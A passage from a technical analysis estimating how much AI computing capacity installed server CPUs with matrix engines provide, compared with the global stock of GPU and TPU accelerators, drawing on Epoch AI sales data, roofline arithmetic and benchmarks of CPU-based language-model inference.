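Company disclosures provide a check on the method. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so if Huang's figures are exact, the model's total for these chips is too low by about 0.85 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5 percent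 of all accelerator capacity sold by then.

Epoch AI's error for Amazon was proportionally larger and in the opposite direction. Before Amazon disclosed its number of Trainium2 chips, Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million, 1.8 times the actual number. The excess was about 0.74 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as the apparent shortfall for NVIDIA. The overall total can therefore be fairly accurate even when one vendor's figure is outside the usual error range of a factor of 1.5.

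The database leaves out some accelerators, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and chips from startups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chip families together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The database also leaves out the processors in consumer devices. Including any of these would make the server CPUs' relative contribution smaller.

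### The accelerator stock in September 2026

Epoch AI's January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents includes NVIDIA data only through late October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 16 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of September 2025 and about 20 million by the end of that year.

Comparing accelerators with the Xeon inventory requires a figure for September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page of data and analyses lists 24 November 2026 as the date of the sales database's latest update. Analyses published around that update include growth rates that can be used to extend the 2025 total.

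Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025 of 2.96 million H100-equivalents for NVIDIA, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The total of 4.5 million is consistent with the rise from about 16 million to 20 million in Epoch AI's totals.

Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26 percent a quarter. At that rate, sales would have been 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2026. Added to the 20 million sold earlier, these would bring the total to about 42 million by the end of September.

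Jason Li of Epoch AI reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the September 2025 total of 16 million by 2.6 also gives 42 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement is a better check on the arithmetic than on the data.

Google's TPUs have followed the trend closely. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that about 800,000 TPUs, worth 2 million H100-equivalents, shipped in the third quarter of 2026. That is about twice Google's figure for the fourth quarter of 2025, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would also double the figure in three quarters.

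NVIDIA may have fallen behind the trend. Its financial results through July included no sales of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and Epoch AI sees weak evidence that overall growth has slowed. If total sales had stayed at 4.5 million H100-equivalents a quarter throughout 2026, the stock would be about 34 million instead of 42 million. That assumption is pessimistic, because Google's shipments alone rose by a million between the second and third quarters.

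### Comparing like with like

The figure of 42 million H100-equivalents covers accelerators sold, while the central Xeon total covers chips in service. The Xeons sold by the same date amount to about 1.54 million H100-equivalents, or 1.57 million with SME at 8 bits. To estimate how many accelerators are operating, Epoch AI assumes a chip enters service a quarter or two after it is sold.

| Basis, end of September 2026 | Server CPUs, INT8 | Accelerators, 8-bit | CPUs relative to accelerators |
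|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 1.57 million | 42 million | 3.7% |
| Operating, accelerators delayed by one quarter | 1.46 million | 33 million | 4.4% |
| Operating, accelerators delayed by two quarters | 1.46 million | 26 million | 5.6% |

All capacities are in H100-equivalents. The delay affects the accelerator total much more than the CPU total because more than a fifth of all accelerator capacity ever sold was sold in the latest quarter. The assumed delay of one quarter may be too long. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, reported about three months between delivery and earning revenue in May 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. But sellers may record a sale before a cloud company receives the chips, which would make the delay after a sale longer.

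With the more realistic range for the Xeons, server CPUs have between 2 and 7 percent as much capacity as operating accelerators. The extreme cases give 1.5 and 11 percent. An error in the estimate of the accelerator stock has a smaller effect. If the true stock were a fifth lower, the central figure would rise from 4.4 to 5.5 percent.

Mixing dates would cause a larger error. Dividing the CPU total for September 2026 by Epoch AI's January figure of 15 million gives nearly 10 percent, more than twice the result when both figures are for the same date.

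Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million. The combined peak of the matrix engines in installed server CPUs is between the two. The CPUs are spread across millions of machines that are also used for other work, so this comparison applies only to theoretical peak. Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone had a higher peak than all these matrix engines.

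### Why four-bit formats widen the gap

AI developers have kept reducing the number of bits they use for each value, from 32 to 8 or even 4 (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can multiply in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, at least twice as fast as in FP8.

AMX has no 4-bit format. A Xeon can store a model's weights in 4 bits to save memory, but it must expand them to INT8 or BF16 before multiplying, so its peak stays at 2,048 operations per cycle per core. The H100 also lacks FP4, so an H100-equivalent based on 8-bit rates does not show the advantage newer chips get from FP4.

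The effect on the ratio depends on how much of the accelerator stock supports FP4. Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, which lists sales by quarter and model, implies that Blackwell chips made up 35 percent of the capacity sold by September 2025. If NVIDIA has kept its share of about two thirds since then and sold almost nothing but Blackwell, these chips now make up about half.

Doubling the rate of that half raises the accelerators' total from 42 million to about 64 million, in units of an H100's 8-bit rate. Server CPUs sold would then have 2.4 percent as much capacity as the accelerators, instead of 3.7 percent. The ratio would fall further if the calculation included FP4 on other companies' chips. These lower ratios apply only to models that still work well with 4-bit arithmetic. For a program that needs BF16, the gap is about the same as before.

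### Xeons inside GPU servers

An accelerator needs a host CPU to run the operating system, prepare data and give the accelerator work. A typical server with eight H100s has two host CPUs. If they are 56-core Xeon Platinum 8480+ chips, together they add 0.23 H100-equivalents to the GPUs' eight, or about 3 percent.

The inventory includes these Xeons because they are server CPUs with AMX, but they are also part of machines that companies buy for AI. The CPU total is therefore not all AI capacity in ordinary servers. Adding it to Epoch AI's total does not count any chip twice, because Epoch AI counts only the accelerators.

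Host CPUs are probably a small part of the fleet. Epoch AI's figures show sales of about 5.9 million Hopper GPUs through late October 2025, including versions for China. If all of them were in eight-GPU servers, those servers would need about 1.5 million CPUs, equal to 6 percent of the number of Xeons with AMX in service. If these CPUs were all 56-core Xeons with AMX, they would provide about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or 12 percent of the Xeon total. The actual figure for Hopper servers must be lower, since some use AMD's EPYC. Servers for TPUs, Trainium and AMD's GPUs also need host CPUs, which would raise the total for hosts.

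Blackwell has changed the pattern because NVIDIA sells most of these GPUs in systems with one of its own Grace CPUs for every two GPUs, and Grace has no matrix engine. A rack with 72 Blackwell GPUs therefore adds 36 server CPUs to the world's total but no matrix-engine capacity.

### How the ratio has moved since 2023

Calculating earlier totals requires the number of Xeons with AMX sold each year and their average core count. The assumed averages are 25 cores in 2023, 27 in 2024, 29 in 2025 and 34 in 2026. They were chosen to reflect Intel's rising revenue per chip and to match the overall average of 30. The accelerator figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

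| Sold by the end of | Xeon cores with AMX | Xeons, H100-equivalents | Accelerators, H100-equivalents | Xeons relative to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 63 million | 0.13 million | 1.6 million | 8.2% |
| 2024 | 211 million | 0.44 million | 6.9 million | 6.4% |
| 2025 | 466 million | 0.97 million | 20 million | 4.8% |
| September 2026 | 742 million | 1.54 million | 42 million | 3.7% |

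The ratio also falls over the same period with both the low and high estimates of the share of Xeons with AMX. It falls from 4.9 to 2.8 percent with the low estimates and from 12 to 4.4 percent with the high ones.

The earliest ratio is the least reliable. Epoch AI's data starts in 2022 for NVIDIA, late 2022 for Google and 2024 for the other companies, so the real accelerator stock in 2023 was somewhat larger than the data shows. Epoch AI estimates that the missing companies made up less than 10 percent of production at the start of 2024 and probably less before that. The 2024 accelerator figure is slightly too high because it includes about 130,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2 that Epoch AI has since removed.

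Both stocks have grown quickly, but the Xeons started from almost nothing in 2023. Xeon capacity grew 3.4-fold in 2024 and 2.2-fold in 2025, and is now growing about 1.9-fold a year. The accelerator stock grew 4.4-fold and 2.9-fold in those years, and is now growing about 2.7-fold a year.

The Xeons' growth is slowing because it has depended largely on the switch to AMX, which can happen only once. The new capacity sold in 2025 was about 1.7 times that sold in 2024, and most of the increase came from this switch. Between those years, the share of Intel's main-line shipments with AMX rose from 50 to 70 percent, while total main-line shipments rose by 14 percent and the average core count rose by 7 percent.

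In 2026, shipments are running about 8 percent above the 2025 rate, the share with AMX has risen from 70 to 80 percent, and the average core count is up by about 17 percent. Together, these changes bring new capacity to only about 1.4 times the 2025 level. Putting AMX in every main-line Xeon would raise it by only another quarter. After that, growth would have to come from more chips, more cores or a faster matrix engine. At the 2026 rates, more chips and more cores would together increase new capacity by about 26 percent a year.

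Accelerator growth has also slowed, but from a much higher rate. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the capacity sold each quarter grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s, so the rate of 2.5-fold since 2024 is a better guide to current growth.

The ratio of CPU to accelerator capacity is well below the overall ratio when only new sales are counted. In the third quarter of 2026, Intel shipped about 2.8 million Xeons with AMX. At 34 cores each, they add nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 percent of the estimated 9 million that accelerators added. The overall ratio will keep falling towards that figure, which is also falling, though AMD's adoption of the ACE matrix extension could interrupt the decline.

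Peak arithmetic also understates how much accelerators have improved for some work. Using Epoch AI's broader Inference Performance Index, Li finds that capacity for running AI agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Xeons' peak grew about 1.9-fold over a similar period. If their capacity for running agents grew at the same rate, accelerators' capacity relative to the Xeons' grew 2.5-fold in one year, rather than the 1.4-fold that peak arithmetic suggests.

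### Intel's total for AI PCs

Intel has published a similar total for personal computers. PC Gamer's *Intel says it has shipped nearly 100 million AI PC processors* reports that Tom Petersen, a senior Intel engineer, put the combined capacity of Intel's AI PC processors at 4 "ZOPS", or 4 × 10^21 operations per second, in a January 2026 briefing. Intel later corrected the number of processors shipped from slightly over 100 million to nearly 100 million as of the end of 2025.

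Intel's figure for PCs, like the server total, multiplies the number of processors by the throughput of each, which works out at about 40 TOP/s. An average 30-core Xeon peaks at about three times that, 123 TOP/s in INT8, but Intel had sold only about 17 million Xeons with AMX by the end of 2025. Their total was 1.9 × 10^21 OP/s, about half of Intel's figure for PCs. The accelerators in Epoch AI's database had about 40 × 10^21 OP/s, ten times the PC figure.

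If Intel's number is a total of dense 8-bit operations, as assumed in these comparisons, the PCs amount to about 2 million H100-equivalents. In the quoted remarks, Petersen doesn't specify the number format, or whether the total includes only the PCs' dedicated AI circuits or also their graphics processors and CPU cores.

Petersen also said that Intel does not collect data on how people use its chips, and that the critical question is how useful all this capacity is. He compared it to the floating-point units in early PCs, which he said went mostly unused for decades before software came to rely on them.

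## How much of the peak does an AI program reach on one server?

A Xeon with AMX sustains roughly 10 to 30 percent of its peak while a language model reads a long prompt, but well under 1 percent while the model writes an answer for a single user. During writing, the chip spends most of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Slow memory limits GPUs in the same way, so it greatly reduces the CPUs' usable capacity but not their share of the world total. Differences in software efficiency do reduce that share, because programs usually get closer to the peak on GPUs than on CPUs.

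### Large multiplications under good conditions

A matrix engine performs best on large multiplications that take their data from cache, the small, fast memory close to the cores. In Intel's small-matrix test, where the data was in cache, AMX's speedup over the vector units was close to the theoretical figure, so AMX reached almost as large a share of its peak as the vector units did of theirs.

The best documented result on SME is 94 percent of peak. *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a library called MPGEMM and its tests on Apple's M4 Pro, whose fastest cores run at 4.4 GHz. MPGEMM reached 7.86 TOP/s when multiplying a 4,096 × 1,536 INT8 matrix by a 1,536 × 24,576 one.

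The 94 percent is relative to 8.4 TOP/s, the highest rate that Deng and colleagues could measure on the chip. Lei and colleagues list a peak of 33.3 TOP/s for the M4 Pro, and the same result is 24 percent of that. The measured peak is more believable because one SME unit reached 4.0 TOP/s in INT8 and 2.0 TFLOP/s in BF16, the rates expected if each outer product takes two cycles at about 3.9 GHz.

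Measurements of AMX on whole chips are much lower. In *KTransformers*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a 36-core Xeon Platinum 8452Y with a peak of 73.7 TFLOP/s, which corresponds to a clock of 2.0 GHz. The computations came from DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides much of each layer into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, reached 5.4 TFLOP/s with Intel's oneDNN library, or 7 percent of the peak.

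KTransformers, Chen and colleagues' system, does better with a different arrangement of the weights in memory. LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) reports up to 21.3 TFLOP/s on one socket, 3.9 times PyTorch's speed. That puts PyTorch at about 5.5 TFLOP/s, close to the 5.4 TFLOP/s on the 8452Y, so the chip was probably the same. If so, KTransformers reached about 29 percent of the chip's peak. Its speed is also close to the 20 TFLOP/s that *DualPace* cites for Sapphire Rapids.

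Intel's mathematics library, oneMKL, seems to be in the same range. Cui and Liu ran it on two 32-core Xeon Platinum 8462Y+ chips, with square matrices from 1,024 to 32,768 numbers on a side. BF16 on AMX was 3.7 to 5.1 times as fast as FP32 on the vector units. In theory it is 16 times as fast at equal clocks, so AMX reached at most 23 to 32 percent of its peak, even if the FP32 code reached its full peak. If AMX ran at a clock 20 percent lower, as on the Xeon 698X, the upper limit is 40 percent.

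| Hardware | Software | Work | Rate | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8452Y, 36 cores | PyTorch with oneDNN | Expert layers, BF16 | 5.4 TFLOP/s | 7% |
| Probably the same chip | KTransformers | Expert layers | 21.3 TFLOP/s | 29% |
| Two Xeon 8462Y+, 64 cores | oneMKL | Square matrices, BF16 | 3.7 to 5.1 times FP32 | At most 23–32% |
| Same, including rearrangement of the inputs | oneMKL | Square matrices, BF16 | 1.5 to 4.3 times FP32 | At most 9–27% |
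| Apple M4 Pro | MPGEMM | Large matrices, INT8 | 7.9 TOP/s | 94% of measured peak |

H100s reach 80 to 85 percent of their peak on large matrix multiplications, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. If the Xeon figures are typical, the average AMX program reaches about a third as high a percentage of its chip's peak as well-tuned GPU code does. Better software could close some of that gap, since software changes alone raised the 8452Y from 7 to 29 percent of its peak.

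### Where the rest of the peak goes

The largest loss comes from supplying the engine with data. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HiNa-MoE*, calculate how much arithmetic a core can do for each byte it loads into its tiles. With blocks of *m* rows and *n* columns of BF16 results, the number is:

*operations per byte loaded = m × n ÷ (m + n)*

The eight tile registers can hold at most a 32 × 32 block of results, which limits a core to 16 operations per byte loaded. A core doing 1,024 operations per cycle must therefore load 64 bytes per cycle. A 56-core Xeon at 2 GHz would need 7,200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in total, but its main memory supplies only 307 GB/s. To run AMX at full speed, each number that arrives from memory must be loaded from cache about 23 times on average.

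Programs cut matrices into pieces that fit in cache, because a piece that is even slightly too big loads much more slowly. On the M4 Pro, Deng and colleagues could load data into the SME unit at about 900 GB/s when it occupied less than 8 megabytes. The speed fell to about 230 GB/s above that size and to 145 GB/s above 16 megabytes. Loading one register at a time instead of four also cut the speed, from 900 GB/s to between 230 and 375 GB/s.

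Rearranging the inputs into the order the engine needs also takes time. In Cui and Liu's tests, including this step cut AMX's advantage over FP32 from 3.7-fold to 1.5-fold for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices. The loss was smaller for larger matrices, which need more arithmetic per number rearranged. A model's weights stay the same between requests, so software can rearrange them once, when it loads the model. Chen and Chen found that rearranging them for every multiplication raised the time for one small step from 0.52 to 1.71 milliseconds.

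Small or awkwardly shaped matrices leave part of the engine unused. A block of results for a single token has one row, which reduces the arithmetic from 16 operations per byte loaded to about one. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with earthquake simulations on the LX2. Many of the matrices are only 5 numbers wide, so a simple program fills at most 5 of the 16 positions in one direction of an SME block. They recovered part of the loss by processing two matrices together.

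In servers with more than one socket, each CPU has its own memory, and reading from another CPU's memory is slower. Yang and colleagues measured 234 GB/s from local memory and 95 GB/s from the other socket on a server with two Xeon Gold 6430 chips. On a four-socket server, the figures were 158 and 32 GB/s. Software that isn't written to account for this difference gains little from the second chip. Chen and colleagues ran one layer of DeepSeek-V3 with an older program, Fiddler, in 6.9 milliseconds on one socket and 5.8 on two.

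### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. Together with the chip's peak and memory bandwidth, it sets an upper limit on speed that engineers call the roofline:

*attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)*

Memory bandwidth limits a program's speed until its intensity, the number of operations it does per byte read from memory, reaches the chip's peak divided by its bandwidth. Above that, arithmetic is the limit. A Xeon 8480+ has eight memory channels, each moving 8 bytes 4.8 billion times a second, or 307 GB/s in total. Its BF16 peak is 115 TFLOP/s, so a program needs to do about 373 operations per byte to keep AMX busy. On an H100, which reads 3,350 GB/s, it needs about 295.

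| Chip | Memory | BF16 peak | Bandwidth | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Xeon with AMX, 30 cores | 8 channels, DDR5-4800 | 61 TFLOP/s | 307 GB/s | 200 operations per byte |
| Xeon 8480+, 56 cores | 8 channels, DDR5-4800 | 115 TFLOP/s | 307 GB/s | 373 |
| Granite Rapids, 128 cores | 12 channels, DDR5-6400 | 262 TFLOP/s | 614 GB/s | 427 |
| Granite Rapids, 128 cores | 12 channels, MRDIMM-8800 | 262 TFLOP/s | 845 GB/s | 310 |
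| LX2 | High-bandwidth memory | 241 TFLOP/s | 4,000 GB/s | 60 |
| LX2 | Ordinary memory | 241 TFLOP/s | 240 GB/s | 1,000 |
| H100 | High-bandwidth memory | 989 TFLOP/s | 3,350 GB/s | 295 |

MRDIMMs are faster memory modules that read from two groups of chips at once. Kechichian advertises 8,000 million transfers a second for Xeon 6 with P-cores, which would put a 12-channel chip's break-even point at 341.

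The LX2 is unusual because it has both fast and ordinary memory. According to Wang and colleagues, its fast memory comes in eight parts of 4 gigabytes, each with a bandwidth of 500 GB/s. To reach the chip's peak, a program that fits into those 32 gigabytes needs much less arithmetic per byte than on any other chip in the table, but a program that spills into ordinary memory needs far more.

The Xeons and the H100 have similar break-even points. A program with an intensity of 10 would be limited to 2.7 percent of the peak on the 8480+ and 3.4 percent on the H100. The 8480+ has 11.6 percent of the H100's speed at peak, and this only drops to 9.2 percent for such a program. For the average Xeon, the ratio rises from 6.2 to 9.2 percent, because a 30-core chip usually has as many memory channels as a 56-core one.

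These bandwidths are nominal, and a real socket of this generation delivers about three quarters of the nominal 307 GB/s. Chen and colleagues give 440 GB/s for a server with two Xeons, or 220 GB/s per socket, and Yang and colleagues measured 234 GB/s for one Xeon. Uncertainty about the AMX clock does not affect the estimated speed of programs limited by memory, because a slower clock lowers the peak without changing the bandwidth.

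### Writing one token at a time

A language model processes the whole prompt in parallel (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read all the weights again for every token when it serves a single user.

A model with 8 billion weights in INT8 takes up 8 gigabytes, and each token takes about 16 billion operations. That is an intensity of 2 operations per byte. On the 8480+:

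*tokens per second = 307 GB/s ÷ 8 GB = 38*

*arithmetic = 38 × 16 billion = 0.61 TOP/s, or 0.3 percent of the 229 TOP/s peak*

On the H100:

*tokens per second = 3,350 GB/s ÷ 8 GB = 419*

*arithmetic = 419 × 16 billion = 6.7 TOP/s, or 0.3 percent of the 1,979 TOP/s peak*

Both chips use less than 1 percent of their arithmetic capacity. Storing the weights in 4 bits would nearly double the speed of both, because they would have half as much data to read.

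Serving several users together raises the intensity. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch, so a batch of 16 does 16 times as much arithmetic on the same weights. If weights were the only data read from memory, the 8480+ would need a batch of about 373 to reach its INT8 peak, and the H100 would need about 295.

Long conversations make this harder because, for each request, the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a KV cache and reads them back at every step. Requests cannot share this data unless they begin with the same text. A typical 8-billion-weight model has 32 layers, and for each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. In a 16-bit format, this takes about 131 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 4,096 tokens adds 0.54 gigabytes per request.

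| Batch size | Xeon 8480+, very short texts | Xeon 8480+, 4,096 tokens each | H100, 4,096 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 tokens/s (0.3% of peak) | 36 tokens/s (0.3%) | 392 tokens/s |
| 16 | 614 tokens/s (4%) | 296 tokens/s (2%) | 3,230 tokens/s |
| 64 | 2,460 tokens/s (17%) | 464 tokens/s (3%) | 5,060 tokens/s |

These are upper limits for the whole batch. The shares of peak leave out the arithmetic on the KV cache, and including it would raise them slightly. With long conversations, going from 16 to 64 users raises the Xeon's output by just over half, because most of the data it reads is then KV cache.

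### Reading a prompt

Prefill has a much higher intensity because the model uses each weight for every token in the prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt, an INT8 model with 8 billion weights performs 2,000 operations per byte of weights, well above the Xeon's INT8 break-even point of 747. Processing the prompt takes 16 trillion operations, which the 8480+ would finish in 0.07 seconds at its peak and 0.35 seconds at 20 percent of its peak. An H100 at 80 percent of its peak would take 0.01 seconds.

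Mixture-of-experts models need much longer prompts to reach the same intensity. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so with a 1,000-token prompt, each expert receives about 31 tokens on average. The prompt would need about 12,000 tokens to raise that average to 373. Memory can therefore limit part of the work even during prefill.

AMX is faster than a CPU's vector units only when a program does enough operations per byte of data it reads from memory. *CoX-MoE* (2026) gives BF16 peaks of about 18 TFLOP/s for AVX-512 vector units and 144 TFLOP/s for AMX on a Sapphire Rapids socket. With a memory bandwidth of 307 GB/s, the vector units could in theory process data as fast as it arrives at up to about 59 operations per byte, so AMX would add no speed below that level.

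In practice, AMX becomes useful at fewer tokens per expert than peak speeds suggest, because vector code also falls short of its peak. In the PyTorch test by Chen and colleagues, AVX-512 reached only 1.8 TFLOP/s. With 220 GB/s of memory bandwidth per socket, that allows about 8 operations per byte read, which is enough for about 8 tokens per expert in BF16. KTransformers uses AVX-512 for up to four tokens per expert and AMX for more.

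### What language models achieve on these servers

Chen and colleagues tested KTransformers on DeepSeek-V3, using two Xeons and an NVIDIA A100 GPU. The model's 671 billion weights don't fit in one GPU's memory, so the experts run on the CPUs and the GPU runs the parts that every token uses.

The system produced 5.87 tokens a second in decode, compared with 4.68 for Fiddler. Postponing some experts' results until the next layer, so that the CPUs and the GPU could work at the same time, increased decode speed by another 33 percent, to about 7.8 tokens a second. This lowered accuracy by no more than 0.5 percent on average.

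For each token, the CPUs run experts containing about 20 billion weights. At 7.8 tokens a second in BF16, they must read about 320 GB/s, or 73 percent of the server's memory bandwidth, but perform only 0.32 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, or 0.2 percent of the two chips' AMX peak. Chen and colleagues report CPU utilisation of almost 100 percent, but this measure includes time the processor spends waiting for memory, so it is a poor guide to the share of peak.

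Memory can limit the CPU even in systems that process many requests together. *TriMoE* (2026) compares ways to divide decode between a GPU, a CPU with AMX and memory modules that contain processors. In a setup similar to KTransformers, memory bandwidth held the CPU's utilisation to 42 percent. Moving the rarely used experts into the memory modules raised utilisation to 75 percent, but ordinary servers don't have such modules.

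The best recent software is already close to the memory limit. HiNa-MoE, the library by Yang and colleagues, makes each socket read mostly from its own memory and reaches up to 96 percent of the measured local bandwidth on the Xeon 6430. Processing 16 tokens per expert took barely longer than processing one, as the roofline predicts. With an NVIDIA A6000 GPU in the same server, decode ran on average 1.22 times as fast with HiNa-MoE as with KTransformers. On newer Xeon 6 processors, LMSYS (2025) reports that the serving software SGLang used 85 percent of memory bandwidth when running DeepSeek. Better software could therefore speed up decode only a little on these chips.

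Decode doesn't depend on a matrix engine. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) describes a two-socket server with one or two consumer GPUs that runs DeepSeek-R1, which is the same size as V3. The server produces 21.5 tokens a second with the original 8-bit weights and 28 with 4-bit weights, which is 1.25 times as fast as KTransformers. The code for the 8-bit weights uses AVX-512, so an AMD server with equally fast memory could do the same work.

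Prefill has more room for improvement than decoding. On the server with the A100, Fiddler processed DeepSeek-V3 prompts at 70 tokens a second, which used about 2 percent of the CPUs' AMX peak. Chen and colleagues report that KTransformers is 4.6 to 19.7 times as fast as earlier systems in prefill. Even a 4.6-fold speedup would raise Fiddler's 2 percent to about 9 percent. SGLang's Xeon version also shows larger gains in prefill. LMSYS found that it produced the first token 6 to 14 times as fast as llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on CPUs, but later tokens only 2 to 4 times as fast.

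A test of HiNa-MoE gives an upper limit for a smaller model, Qwen2-57B-A14B, which uses 14 billion of its 57 billion weights for each token. With no experts assigned to the GPU, the server read at most 1,358 tokens a second. If the CPUs had done all of that arithmetic, they would have sustained 38 TFLOP/s, or 28 percent of the 134 TFLOP/s that Yang and colleagues give for the two chips. The GPU probably did much of the arithmetic, so the true percentage must be lower.

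### Language models on SME

SMEPilot, the system by Chen and Chen, chooses whether to run each step of a model on SME, the ordinary cores or both. SME adds arithmetic capacity but no memory bandwidth. On the M4 Pro, the ordinary cores could read 247 GB/s and the SME units 224 GB/s, and using both together was no faster. SMEPilot therefore runs decode for one user on the ordinary cores, uses SME for moderate batches and combines the two for long prompts.

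In tests on a phone chip, the M4 Pro and a server with a Kunpeng 920, SMEPilot was up to 3.94 times as fast as llama.cpp. At batch sizes of 1 and 2 it was about as fast as llama.cpp, because memory limited the speed. Some of the gain at larger batch sizes comes from better use of the ordinary cores, so it doesn't measure SME alone. Chen and Chen used only 10 threads on the Kunpeng, so the test doesn't show what the whole chip can sustain.

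According to their list of test machines, the Kunpeng 920 72F8 has one SME unit per core, but the central estimate of the fleet's peak is based on one unit for every eight cores. If all 500,000 Kunpeng chips in that estimate had a full-rate unit in each core, they would add about 86,000 H100-equivalents instead of 11,000, and the total for server CPUs would rise by about 5 percent.

### Are CPUs a good match for models under 20 billion parameters?

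Intel's Kechichian recommends Xeons for running language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters (weights), as part of AI agents that also search databases, call other programs and check permissions. For larger models, the CPU would only coordinate the work. In the same presentation, Kechichian acknowledges that GPUs or other accelerators are best for answering single prompts, where most of the time goes into running the model.

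The roofline allows a simple test. The table gives the highest possible decode speed for one user, with INT8 weights and a short text:

| Chip | 8 billion weights | 20 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8480+ | 38 tokens/s | 15 tokens/s | 4 tokens/s |
| Granite Rapids, DDR5-6400 | 77 tokens/s | 31 tokens/s | 9 tokens/s |
| Granite Rapids, MRDIMM-8800 | 106 tokens/s | 42 tokens/s | 12 tokens/s |
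| H100 | 419 tokens/s | 168 tokens/s | 48 tokens/s |

If 20 tokens a second is fast enough, Intel's threshold is reasonable for the largest Granite Rapids chips, even if they deliver only three quarters of their nominal bandwidth. It is too high for the 8480+, which would produce about 11 tokens a second from a 20-billion-weight model at three quarters of its nominal bandwidth. Storing the weights in 4 bits would raise that to about 20.

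The total number of weights is a poor criterion for mixture-of-experts models, though. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights, above Intel's limit, but it uses only 3 billion for each token. The 8480+ could in principle produce 100 tokens a second with it, more than twice as many as with an ordinary model with 8 billion weights.

Long prompts are a bigger problem for Intel's case, and agents often have them because they read documents and the results of earlier steps. Processing a 10,000-token prompt with a 20-billion-weight model takes about 400 trillion operations, not counting the comparisons between tokens. At 20 percent of the INT8 peak, the 8480+ would need almost 9 seconds and the 128-core Granite Rapids about 4. An H100 at 80 percent of its peak would need a quarter of a second. A GPU therefore has a large advantage with long prompts or many users. A Xeon is a sensible choice for small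 models with short prompts and few users, particularly if the server is already installed and has spare capacity.

### Sustained rates for the fleet

Training has a high arithmetic intensity, like prefill, but measured rates are low. KTransformers also supports fine-tuning a finished model with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With AMX and several GPUs, it fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 at about 40 tokens a second. The model uses 37 billion weights per token, and this kind of training takes about four operations per weight, so the whole system sustains about 6 TFLOP/s. On a server with two 36-core Xeons, that would be 4 percent of the AMX peak even if the CPUs did all the computation.

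The LX2 did better in the large training run by Zhang and colleagues. It reached 38 TFLOP/s per chip, or 16 percent of its BF16 peak, counting the time the chips spent exchanging data.

| Work | Sustained share of peak | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 10–30% | KTransformers and HiNa-MoE |
| Decode, one user | 0.2–0.5% | Roofline and KTransformers |
| Decode, batches of 16 to 64 | 2–17% | Roofline only |
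| Training | 4–16% | LoRA on Xeons, large run on the LX2 |

The upper figure for one user is for the average Xeon, which has fewer cores to share the same bandwidth.

At 20 percent of their peak, all installed Xeons with AMX could together sustain about 0.28 × 10^21 BF16 operations per second in prefill. That equals about 360,000 H100s running at 80 percent of their peak, or 1.1 percent of the 33 million H100-equivalents in operation. Accelerators rarely sustain 80 percent in complete programs. If they sustain 40 percent, the Xeons have 2.2 percent as much capacity as the accelerators, which is still half the ratio of their peak rates.

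For decode, total memory bandwidth is a better measure than peak arithmetic. At 307 GB/s each, 23 million Xeons can read about 7.1 exabytes (7.1 × 10^18 bytes) per second. Newer chips have faster memory, but some owners leave memory slots empty. The four-socket server that Yang and colleagues used had six modules per socket instead of eight. The total is 3.2 exabytes per second with 14 million sockets at 230 GB/s, and 13.1 exabytes per second with 32 million at 410 GB/s.

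The accelerators' memory bandwidth is roughly proportional to their number of H100-equivalents. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, reads 8,000 GB/s and counts as about 2.5 H100s. That is 3,200 GB/s per H100-equivalent, close to the H100's 3,350 GB/s. At 3,350 GB/s each, the 33 million H100-equivalents in operation can together read about 110 exabytes per second.

| | Peak 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
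|---|---|---|
| Xeons with AMX | 2.8 × 10^21 OP/s | 7.1 exabytes/s |
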